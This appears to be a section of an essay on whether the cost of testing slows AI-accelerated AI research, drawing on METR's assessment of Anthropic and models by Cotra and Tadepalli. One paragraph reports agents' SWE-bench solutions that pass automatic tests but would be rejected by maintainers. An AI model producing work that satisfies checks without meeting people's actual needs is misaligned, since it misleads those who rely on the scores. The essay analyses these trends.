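Cheap checks also improve training. The program that confirms a finished proof can grade millions of attempts during training, and developers use these grades in reinforcement learning to make successful behaviour more likely. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, one of them built from mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models, which learn largely in this way, seem to have driven the acceleration. Plentiful, accurate rewards could therefore have made models good at mathematics even if comparing two versions of a model had been as expensive there as in other fields.

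Long tasks and noisy results hinder both training and the testing of changes, so the two effects are hard to separate. A task that takes an agent ten hours gives a training process only one reward in that time, and a self-improvement loop only one test result. Comparing fields can show that easier checking helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from accepting the right changes rather than from better training.

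Mathematics and programming also have huge public collections of worked solutions to train on, while much of the practical knowledge about training large models stays inside companies. Epoch AI suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and that much of the rest may come from a few changes that help more at larger scale. Such changes would be especially expensive to test, because small experiments would understate their value.

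METR lists uneven spending among the possible reasons why security sped up so much more than optimisation. Anthropic, for example, announced in April that it would donate up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Secrecy is another possible reason. AI companies have good reason to hide improvements to their algorithms, so public records may miss an acceleration that is already happening. The gains they announce are often efficiency gains that are easy to measure. OpenAI, for instance, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol helped raise the efficiency of generating text by more than 15%.

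A cheap test can also exaggerate progress. METR's *Notes* summarise an experiment in which maintainers of software projects reviewed agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests. If a test is cheap because it leaves out much of what people want, scores will rise faster than the usefulness of the work.

### Anthropic's faster progress

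The best evidence about overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

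METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

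*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding counts against a severe testing bottleneck in the near future. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the redactions covered details of bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) singles out the bottleneck analysis as an unfortunate loss. Readers of the public version therefore can't judge how METR ruled out a shortage of experiments.

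The estimate also measures progress on well-specified tasks with clear answers, where testing should be least of a problem. METR is uncertain how this progress relates to broader abilities. People's productivity has become harder to measure directly. In February, METR (2026) reported that its latest experiment on AI-assisted programming was unreliable, partly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

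### How strong could the brake still be?

Nobody knows how fast AI would have progressed if tests were free, so fast progress doesn't refute the argument about testing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a sense of how large the difference could be. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Cotra starts from the fact that AI capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. In a simple model where research labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour increases,

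speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour)

so algorithms improving two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Allowing for ideas that have become harder to find, Cotra puts the figure at about ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that some of Anthropic's staff report informally. If experiments had grown tenfold along with labour, the same model would predict algorithmic progress about three times faster still. The scarcity of experiments could thus be costing Anthropic a great deal even while its progress accelerates. The model assumes this scarcity, though, so it can't serve as evidence for it.

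Anthropic may also have overcome part of the problem by buying more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of this compute. Allowing for this lowers the estimated share of the acceleration caused by AI from METR's 80% to less than half. METR's finding that training compute didn't grow faster doesn't contradict this, since compute for experiments is separate. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration shows that a rich company could pay for more testing, but not that a software intelligence explosion, whose hardware is fixed, could manage with the tests it already has.

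The measured speed does set a limit on how much of the work could have been waiting for tests. Suppose benchmark scores reflect the speed of Anthropic's whole development process, and tests take as long as they did before October 2025. By Amdahl's law, a process that has become 1.9 times as fast can't have spent more than 1/1.9, or 53%, of its time on tests at the start. The exact share depends on how much faster everything else became:

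| Everything except tests | Tests' share of the time before | Tests' share now | Further speed-up possible without faster tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as fast | 29% | 55% | 1.8 times |
| 10 times as fast | 47% | 90% | 1.1 times |
| Unlimited speed | 53% | 100% | none |

In this calculation, "tests" include anything else that AI has not sped up, such as waiting for a large training run to finish. The figures also depend on which METR estimate is used. With METR's estimate of 1.4, which included other developers, the upper limit on the initial share rises from 53% to 71%.

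A doubling of speed could therefore mean either that the brake is weak and progress can still accelerate a lot, or that the process now spends nearly all its time waiting for tests. Under Amdahl's law, Cotra's tenfold estimate for labour would point to the second case. It would not under Cotra's own model, in which labour can partly replace experiments, because progress would keep speeding up as labour grew. METR's failure to find a bottleneck favours the first case, but Anthropic withheld the evidence behind it.
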